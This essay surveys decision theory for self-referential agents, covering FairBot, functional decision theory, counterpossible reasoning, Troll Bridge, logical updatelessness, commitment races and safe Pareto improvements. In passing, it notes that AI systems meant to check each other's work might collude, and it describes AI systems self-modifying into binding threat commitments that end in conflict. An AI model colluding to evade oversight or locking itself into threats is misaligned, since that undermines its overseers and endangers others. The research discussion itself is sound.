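The theorems about FairBot are secure, and they made an old argument more precise. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should cooperate if each knows the other is rational. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". The argument depends on the players being so alike that both will make the same decision, and critics doubted that real players could be sure of this. FairBot needs a proof about what its opponent will do, and the opponent can be quite unlike it. The theorems also corrected a mistake that nearly everyone makes about the supposed infinite regress.

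The implications for rational choice are less clear. FairBot has no utility function, and Duclaux and colleagues note that programs of this kind make no reference to payoffs. FairBot would run the same search if cooperating were a disaster for both players. The person who submits FairBot makes the choice, and can follow CDT in doing so, because the opponent will read the submitted code and the choice of code therefore causally affects what the opponent does. A defender of CDT can thus accept every theorem as an answer to the design question. The theorems also don't use UDT's most distinctive idea, since FairBot has no prior and no observations that it could decline to update on.

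The results depend on programs being able to read each other's source code. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that see only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, the only outcomes in pure equilibria are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their experiments, cooperation mostly increased as the programs could see more. More cooperation isn't always good, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might use the same information to collude. Human beings can't read each other in this way, and Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

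FairBot's designers also decided in advance which outcome it should look for. The choice is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but other games have several good outcomes that favour different players, so the programs would have to bargain. In the discussion of the halting-oracle model, one contributor wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

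Critch thinks the result does challenge CDT. He imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so CDT implies that the second FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch calls this reasoning misplaced, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. But a two-boxer can grant that this never happens and still insist, as Lewis did about replicas, that the second FairBot would have gained by defecting. They disagree about what would have happened if a program had returned something it provably does not return. Slepnev's agents avoided that question by acting on whatever conditionals they could prove, but the five-and-ten problem showed that a provable conditional may be a worthless guide to action.

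## Fourth episode: supposing that a computation had a different output

A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose supposition is logically impossible, as in "if this program, which returns 1, returned 2". TDT needed such conditionals, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the lack of a way to evaluate them as one of the theory's gaps. In 2017, he and Nate Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which expressed TDT's main idea as a short formula. The formula takes the answers to counterpossible questions as an input, and nobody has found a general way to supply them. Progress stalled at this point, whereas each earlier episode had produced a working algorithm or a theorem.

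### The formula and the graph

Yudkowsky had explained TDT with two calculators working out the same product. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a similar pair, both adding 6,288 and 1,048, and say that the displays *subjunctively depend* on the function the calculators compute. If a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, her note depends on the display causally as well as subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, their colours are merely correlated, because one would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one in place of the other.

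CDT holds fixed whatever does not causally depend on the act, while FDT holds fixed whatever does not subjunctively depend on the output of the agent's decision function. In the paper's notation, P is the agent's probabilities, x its observations, V the value of the outcome and E an expected value. Each theory chooses the act a that maximizes a different quantity:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

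FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It sets one variable, follows the arrows out of it to recalculate everything downstream, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT applies it to a graph of causes and effects. FDT's graph, G, also contains variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever depends on them. One of these variables, FDT(P, G, x), stands for the output of the calculation the agent is performing. The calculation can refer to its own output without a problem because the agent can name the output before knowing what it is.

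Like a UDT agent, an FDT agent doesn't discard the possibilities that its observations rule out. It uses its observation x only to select which variable to set. An agent looking at a full transparent box sets the output for the input "full" and still considers cases in which the box is empty. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent sets a whole policy, as in UDT1.1.

The graph for Newcomb's problem is much like TDT's, with arrows from the decision function's output to the act and to the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as under EDT. An FDT agent that has worked this out is 99% sure the opaque box is full, but this gives it no reason to switch to taking both. To evaluate that option, it sets the output to "both boxes", and in that scenario the opaque box is probably empty.

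The smoking lesion has a different graph, with no arrow from the decision function to the cancer. In the paper's version, people with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal cancer and everyone else has a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion makes people love smoking, so people with and without it have different utility functions and therefore run different decision functions. The agent can't tell which one it is running. Let p be its probability that it has the lesion, and q its probability that the decision function of people *without* the lesion outputs "smoke". An agent who has the lesion calculates:

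smoke = p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

refrain = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

Smoking is better by 1,000p. The philosophers Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke, but FDT recommends both with a single rule.

| | What the agent supposes | What changes with it in Newcomb's problem | What changes with it in the smoking lesion |
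|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | News of its act | The prediction | The chance of cancer |
| CDT | A different physical act | Nothing about the prediction | Nothing about cancer |
| FDT | A different output of its decision function | The prediction | Nothing about cancer |

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion "badly confused", because an EDT agent has to believe false statistics to be in it, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, which is a problem for EDT even if the agent knows itself perfectly. The agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is the case. Either there are no termites and the agent will pay on getting the letter, or there are termites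 and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so EDT recommends paying. But if t is the probability of termites, the average losses are:

agent who pays = 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

agent who refuses = 1,000,000t

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The CDT agent thinks it would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

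### An operator nobody could define

A decision function that outputs "one box" on some input does so by logical necessity. When an FDT agent compares two options, it supposes that its decision function outputs each in turn, and at least one of these suppositions is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling 3,159. Every FDT recommendation therefore depends on counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents.

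Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote the formula with an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They didn't know how to define this operator, so they required someone to supply the graph with each problem. Supplying the graph is easy for Newcomb's problem, because the story includes a predictor who has modelled the agent. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would have to draw its own graph. They call finding a method for drawing it "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they accept that lacking one puts FDT at a disadvantage to CDT.

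They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at thinking through the implications.

A commenter in a 2026 debate about FDT on LessWrong gave a more exact example. Computers often check whether a large number is prime with a test that uses randomly chosen numbers. In the standard version, a number that isn't prime has at least a three-in-four chance of failing each round, so a number that passes many rounds is almost certainly prime. Calculating how probable this is requires asking how likely the passes would be if the number weren't prime. If the number is prime, that question is a counterpossible, but it still has a clear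 answer.

The answer is clear because a theorem covers every number that isn't prime. We have no such theorem about decision functions and everything that might depend on them. The person running the test also doesn't yet know whether the number is prime, whereas an agent may already know that it will reject the option it is evaluating.

### Schwarz's worries

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and he published many of his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out what would be true if FDT had a different output, and he knew of no good model of impossible suppositions they could use.

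He had three more specific worries. The first is about proofs by contradiction, where a mathematician supposes something false and accepts whatever follows, however absurd. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If suppositions work this way in FDT, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would have been empty, and would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill raises a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine a world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, he gets a world with no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value.

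Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent, because the agent would suppose something that the basic axioms of arithmetic rule out while presumably remaining certain of those axioms. His third worry is that the supposition concerns what FDT outputs anywhere and at any time. Say FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. When an agent supposes that FDT outputs A in the first problem, does it still hold B′ fixed in the second? If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

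The graph answers the first worry. An FDT agent sets one variable and recalculates only what the arrows lead to, rather than adding a false statement to its axioms and seeing what follows, so no contradiction arises. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper. The scenarios are tools for choosing rather than beliefs, so perhaps they needn't be coherent. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim elsewhere that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler principles, applies to FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherence, so they can't rely on both defences. The third worry remains, because the arrows determine what else changes and nobody has said how to draw them.

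Schwarz also suggested that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would be the case if it were the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition, and he could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't used it. The 2017 paper considers something close to it, an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor has modelled the agent's *actual* function, so the agent must still imagine that model giving a different answer.

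This reply seems too quick for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined a different kind of agent, and ordinary causation would account for the changed prediction. The suggestion has more trouble with a twin who developed separately on the far side of the universe. Nothing causal connects the two, so if this agent had been of another kind, its twin would apparently have stayed as it was. We could insist that they would still have been twins, but then we are deciding what to hold fixed, which is the question FDT left open.

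### Whether causal models are any better off

Defenders of FDT in the 2026 debate replied that CDT has much the same difficulty. One accepted that it is unclear how to construct graphs of logical dependence, but said that Pearl's account of causation is circular too, because it relies on interventions without explaining what an intervention fundamentally is. Another said that Lewis's account of counterfactuals considers the closest possible world where the agent acts differently, and asked whether there is any fact about which world is closest.

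Some academic philosophers have found a related problem in CDT. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different choice now would have required either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, reports that several philosophers have used this to construct counterexamples to the classic version of CDT. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes a theory of counterfactuals on which a different choice would have required neither. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the similar point that a deterministic CDT agent also imagines itself doing something it can't do.

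So CDT's foundations are less secure than its supporters sometimes suggest, but FDT has the harder problem. A different act may conflict with the laws and the past together, but not with logic. We can also learn about causes by experiment, for example by giving a drug to one group of patients and withholding it from another, whereas we can't create a group for whom arithmetic is different.

### Which systems run the same algorithm?

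MacAskill questioned whether FDT's arrows represent any fact. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer and is running a different algorithm. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. The physical facts about the machines fit either description.

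Whether a predictor's simulation of the agent runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how we read the simulation's symbols, so FDT would recommend one box on one reading and both boxes on another. MacAskill accepts that philosophers have theories of when a physical process carries out a computation, but most of these theories allow one process to carry out a great many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

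Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. FDT would presumably treat these only as correlations and take both boxes. MacAskill could not be sure without an account of subjunctive dependence, so he called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill answered that doing so would remove much of the theory's appeal, since the case for one-boxing had never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods.

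In 2026 another commenter proposed that the two calculators in the puzzle are running the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter admitted that this fails when you already know both outputs, but an agent that is still deciding doesn't know its own. Suppose an agent in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma against its twin in a blue room. The twin's program is written in the same language as the agent's, except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The agent can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, and that swapping "red" and "blue" doesn't either. It follows that if the agent cooperates, so does the twin. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that writes its minus signs backwards.

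This deals with MacAskill's example, but it's unclear what "helps you work out" means. If it covers any evidence, the agent's choice is also evidence about its genes and its nationality, and FDT becomes a version of EDT that avoids smoking. A critic in the same debate showed that counting only evidence about other algorithms doesn't solve the problem. A program could detect the lesion and then both damage the agent's health and make the agent want to smoke, and the agent's choice would be evidence about that program too.

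The commenter meant, more strictly, that the agent should assume it cooperates and see what it can *deduce*. Slepnev's agents worked roughly this way, and deduction led them into the five-and-ten problem, where an agent turns down $10 because of a proof that its own choice makes valid. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* had already set out the alternatives in 2015, one based on graphs and the other on searching for proofs. Someone has to draw the graphs, and the proof-based approach turned out to have a further problem.

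### Beliefs about unproved facts, and a bridge

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied one missing part in 2016 with *logical induction*, a theory of reasonable belief about unproved mathematical facts. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. It therefore learns patterns long before it can prove them. For example, it will give a remote digit of pi about a one-in-ten chance of being 7 until it has time to calculate the digit. Logical induction provides much of what Dai wanted from his "mathematical intuition", but it doesn't tell an agent how to choose. *An Approach to Logically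 Updateless Decisions* identifies two remaining obstacles: reasoning sanely about acts the agent does not take, and deciding without updating on mathematical facts.

The first obstacle turned out to be worse than it looked. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a result by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs in PA, as Slepnev's agents did, and is designed to avoid the five-and-ten problem.

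Mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the agent could simply cross. But PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion:

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing brings something better, such as 10. Since the agent does cross, PA has proved two incompatible results and is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.
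4. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross, which is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because PA can't prove its own consistency. But it is strange for the agent to be *certain* that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

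In a second version, the agent uses probabilities, so it could weigh the risk. It has a safeguard that makes it perform any act it assigns probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this safeguard. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would end badly, however unlikely it considers a fault in its own logic. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit. Demski also describes an agent that uses logical induction and faces the bridge repeatedly. It may cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, but it eventually finds the proof and never chooses to cross again.

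One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether it would be crazy to make it. A player who starts by assuming that only a lunatic would make the move, and would then go on to lose, will reject good moves for no reason. Demski considers the bridge a better version of the smoking lesion, since the agent avoids an act only because the act would be a sign that something is wrong with the agent.

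Slepnev and Nesov's rule of playing chicken with the universe had protected such agents from the five-and-ten problem, but every version of Troll Bridge relies on some form of that rule. Dropping it would make the agents vulnerable to spurious proofs again.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed a solution. Eisenstat had suggested looking for constraints on an agent's counterfactual beliefs, much as probability theory constrains beliefs without saying which ones are correct. An agent could then expect crossing to go well even while supposing that it has a proof to the contrary, which would block the argument at step 2. But Demski also argued that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. He concluded that the two kinds of expectation should agree in real situations but be allowed to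 differ inside a hypothetical one, such as the supposition that PA has proved crossing to be bad. He had not yet constructed a theory with this property, and he said that none of the proposals he was considering would handle counterfactual mugging.

### A digit of pi for a coin

The second obstacle appears when Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on an even digit. To someone who hasn't worked out the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so being an agent who pays is worth $4,950 on average, as with the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version by Wei Dai in which someone has to write the agent's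 decision algorithm before they can calculate the digit. That person would want the agent to pay even after the agent sees a proof that the digit is even. An agent is *logically updateless* if it decides using the beliefs it had before working out some mathematical fact.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out that such an agent should pay Omega but should still calculate the digit if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Suppose the agent can stake $100 at even odds on either answer. If it guesses, it gains nothing on average, but if it calculates the digit first, it is sure to win $100. The agent can follow both policies as long as learning the digit doesn't affect what it does when Omega asks for money.

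It is harder to say which beliefs the agent should start from. If p is its initial probability that the digit is even, paying is the better policy when

(1 − p) × 10,000 > p × 100

which means when p is below about 0.99. An agent that begins with no idea about the digit should pay, but one that starts out finding it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. With a coin, the moment before the toss is a natural starting point. But pi never had a different 10,000th digit, so the starting point depends on how much arithmetic the agent, or whoever built it, had done by then.

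*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a practical compromise using logical inductors. An inductor that has run only briefly selects a policy for using the beliefs of an inductor that runs for much longer. This solves several of the standard problems, but the post expresses doubt that it will give the kind of insight a real solution would. Someone still has to decide how long to run the first inductor. If it ran too briefly, it would choose a policy based on foolish beliefs, but if it ran too long, it might already have worked out the digit.

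The alignment researcher Martín Soto studied the problem with Demski, using logical inductors. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) reports that their framework left exactly what to update on as a "free parameter". Letting its choices depend on a fact helps an agent in some situations but hurts it in others. The agent can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. One reader proposed that the agent update on everything it calculates but on nothing it observes. This agent would refuse to pay in the pi version, and the reader accepted that loss. Soto replied with an old argument of the philosopher W. V. Quine's, that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information.

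Even if everyone agreed about the starting beliefs, Omega would have trouble working out what the agent would have done. With a coin, Omega can run a copy of the agent, tell it that the coin landed the other way, and watch what it does, without any inconsistency. Soto explains in a 2023 draft why this fails for a digit of pi. If Omega tells the copy that the digit has the other parity, the copy may do the calculation itself, find that Omega is wrong, and perhaps conclude that it is in a simulation. Omega would therefore have to make the copy's calculation give the false answer. This requires knowing which part of the copy's thinking counts as calculating that digit, and Soto says that we have no principled way to identify it.

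A reader objected that some part of the copy must be doing the calculation, so the idea is at least meaningful. Another reader thought that Omega could edit the agent's knowledge of the digit and whatever follows from it, in which case the agent should obviously pay. Someone replied by asking for an algorithm that finds the piece of knowledge to edit in an arbitrary mind, and suggested trying it on a simple mind such as the early language model GPT-2. There may be many ways to make such an edit, and the agent could pay under some and refuse under others.

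The first reader also wondered whether the agent could treat the result of a calculation as another observation that might be mistaken. The agent would then consider a possible world in which it has made an error and the digit is odd. This avoids the impossible supposition, but it gives the wrong answer for an agent that is good at arithmetic. By the inequality above, the agent should pay only if it thinks there is at least about a 1% chance that its calculation is wrong.

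Supporters of these theories still treated the central question as open in 2026, when Demski's essay on calibrated problems, *Coherent Care*, did not settle which mathematical truths a prior should contain. Logicians are also still working on counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, because there is no possible world where the supposition holds and the conclusion fails. A logic that made some of them false could answer Schwarz's worry about round squares. But a logic only determines which counterpossibles follow from which others, and an FDT agent also has to know whether the predictor it faces would have made a different prediction.

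## Fifth episode: commitment races between updateless agents

In most of the problems that led people to UDT, one agent makes a choice and everything else reacts to it in a fixed way. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the predictor Omega has nothing to gain and doesn't bargain. An agent facing such a predictor does well to choose the best policy at the start and keep to it. But if the predictor is another agent with its own aims, it can also commit to a policy, and the two policies may be incompatible.

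### The race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The table gives Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The best response to someone who is certain to dare is to swerve, so a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will get 5 against any opponent who responds sensibly. The AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described what happens when both drivers understand this in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). Agents who care only about the consequences of their acts are bullies, he wrote, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Two such agents will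 each want to commit before the other does.

Suppose each driver has one chance to commit to daring, and must decide whether to take it without knowing what the other has done. A driver who waits will find out before the cars meet, and will swerve if the other has committed. If both wait, both swerve. Let q be the probability that the other driver commits. Then:

commit = q × (−9) + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 14q

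wait = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Committing is better whenever q is below 1/6. Two drivers who each think the other unlikely to commit will therefore both commit and get −9, even though each acted sensibly given their beliefs. They could have avoided the crash by learning more about each other first, but a driver known to do that gets only 1 against anyone who commits.

Fair-minded agents can also end up in this position. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly because each uses a different textbook formula for dividing the gains from a bargain. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war.

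One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so perhaps machines won't either. Kokotajlo replied that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program can by altering its code. He was not certain that the problem is big. But he recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was now glad he had had no way to bind himself.

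### Logical time

Here, "first" refers to the order in which agents who can predict each other work out each other's reasoning, not to clock time. Alignment researchers call this order *logical time*. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that game theorists call two moves simultaneous if neither player knows the other's move when choosing, so the flow of information matters more than the order of events.

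Suppose a program thinks for one second and then commits to daring. Its opponent ran a year earlier and swerved, because it had thought for an hour and worked out that the program would make this commitment. The commitment came first in logical time, even though it was made a year after the swerve, because the opponent's choice depended on the commitment and the commitment did not depend on the opponent's choice.

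An agent can therefore get ahead in logical time by thinking less. This suits a UDT agent, because learning of another agent's commitment later won't change its policy. Kokotajlo compared going updateless to making many commitments at once. Going updateless helps against an opponent who simply makes the best of whatever the agent does. When two UDT agents meet, each wants to fix its policy before the other does, but also wants to know how the other will react. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

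Soto argued that the trade-off over mathematical facts also applies to facts about an opponent. An agent can avoid a crash by responding to what it learns about its opponent, but the opponent can exploit this. Ignoring the information prevents that exploitation but risks a crash. Even thinking in general terms about what opponents tend to do may teach the agent something it would have been better off ignoring.

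Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has a reason to stay ignorant, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its past self would have wanted. He is right about learning, but the past self still had to decide which facts should affect the agent's acts, and it may have decided badly because it knew little. Another reader thought agents could protect themselves by acting on random numbers that no opponent could predict. That makes an agent harder to exploit, but in a commitment race the agent wants its opponent to predict it.

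It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compared an agent that commits early to daring with a gambler who stakes everything on one bet. Such an agent does very well if most opponents are timid and disastrously if they are not, so more cautious agents may survive longer. But they may also lose most of their resources to bolder ones. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligent systems would all converge on one high level of updatelessness.

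### When the defectors do better

Another puzzle about groups involves no threats. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. UDT agents make up 90% of the population and CDT agents the other 10%. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody can tell which type they are facing.

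The CDT agents defect. The UDT agents all reason in the same way, so each of them treats its choice as the choice of all of them. If x is the proportion of UDT agents in the population, each of them gets on average:

if they cooperate = 3x

if they defect = 1

They therefore cooperate whenever x is above one third. In this population, the averages are:

UDT agent = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

CDT agent = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

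The UDT agents can do this calculation too, but it does not help them. If they defected, everyone would get 1.

Wei Dai calls the puzzle *2TDT-1CDT*, after a version with two TDT agents and one CDT agent. He had already raised a similar problem in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In that problem, Omega asks two people to design an AI each. The AIs will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Dai did not think the two people would be irrational to defect if they played the game themselves, so it seemed that they should program their AIs to defect too. But to do so they would have to add an exception to an updateless algorithm, and he disliked exceptions.

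The puzzle weakens two arguments for UDT. The older one is that one-boxers end up rich. Here the CDT agents end up richer, and UDT's supporters can't use the two-boxer's usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, because nobody knows who the CDT agents are. The other argument is that CDT agents would want to replace their own decision procedure. A CDT agent in this population averages 4.6 and would average about 2.7 if it became a UDT agent, so it would rather stay as it is. The UDT agents don't want to change either because, as Dai explained in 2023, each would reason that if it turned itself into a CDT agent, the other UDT agents would do the same.

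One reader replied that the CDT agents do well because they differ from the majority, which has little to do with CDT itself. A program that always defected would do just as well. A UDT agent also could never have gotten 4.6, because its choice matches the choices of 90% of the population, so it could get only 2.7 or 1, and it got 2.7.

This is a good reply, but it resembles Lewis's defence of two-boxing, that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. A supporter of UDT can point out that in Newcomb's problem anyone who takes one box gets rich, whereas here defecting brings 4.6 to a member of the minority and 1 to a member of the majority. So an agent's payoff depends on how many others reason as it does, as well as on what it chooses. The claim that UDT "wins" must then either be limited to problems where agents who choose alike do equally well, or mean only that UDT picks the best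 option open to a UDT agent.

Slepnev had asked in 2009 what would stop defectors from spreading. He imagined a world of TDT agents in which a child is born with a mutation that makes him use CDT. The child looks like everyone else and prospers. If agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, then with the payoffs above, the CDT agents multiply until UDT agents make up only a third of the population. Below that level the UDT agents defect too, and everyone gets a payoff of 1.

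Yudkowsky suggested that the majority might deter this by defecting as soon as a noticeable group of defectors appeared. Slepnev answered that mutations don't respond to incentives. Yudkowsky was himself very unsure of his suggestion. He said it raised the unsolved question of who acts first, and he compared the problem to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken.

People working on UDT thus knew from the beginning about the difficulties posed by groups of agents. But they mostly compared decision theories on examples with one agent and a predictor, where UDT did very well. This success was weak evidence about how UDT would do among other agents who also commit and compete, where it turned out to face its hardest tests. Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists both 2TDT-1CDT and commitment races among the unsolved problems,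 and adds that game theory is generally more confusing under UDT than anything a CDT agent has to deal with.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may have overlooked something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, but only after predicting how Alice will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare even after seeing it dare, and dares if her policy is to swerve in that case.

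There may also be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. Let p be the probability that she faces one. With the payoffs in the table above, her two policies are worth:

always dare = (1 − p) × 5 + p × (−9) = 5 − 14p

swerve if the predictor dares = 1

Always daring is better if p is below 2/7. (Macé and colleagues use different payoffs, for which the threshold is 1/10.)

Now suppose that Alice had not thought of crazy predictors when she chose her policy, so she committed to always daring. She then sees the predictor dare and realizes that it might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and adopts the policy that would have been best given that probability. She is still choosing by her prior, which she has corrected, whereas ordinary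 updating would treat the predictor's daring as evidence that it is crazy.

But a normal predictor can foresee all this. If her corrected value of p is above 2/7, the predictor can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets 1, although she would have got 5 from the same predictor by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would follow that policy and accept being exploited sometimes. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the open-minded approach.

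The approach needs a separate account of which priors an agent should have had, and it does not yet cover logical uncertainty. A fixed policy may also be easier for other agents to simulate, and therefore a more effective commitment. This may give an open-minded agent a reason to become closed-minded, which would restart the race.

### Making conflict cheaper

Other researchers have tried to reduce the damage from incompatible commitments without changing who gives way to whom. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents play that never leaves any of them worse off, however they would have played without it, and sometimes leaves them better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. They could tell their representatives to hold a lottery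 instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it comes to care about in addition to what it already values. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent can then threaten the harmless thing, and less is lost if they carry out the threat.

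The Chicken payoffs used here come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). In its example, Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for them. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and the players can share it if they can pay each other. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do.

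| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and receives 3 of Player 1's 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery worth −2 to each, with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

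Every payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the new game has the same strategic structure, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume people would play it the same way. Each outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces. A player who expects to win at Chicken would reject a plain agreement to take 4 each, but has no reason to reject the slips, because winning still brings 5.

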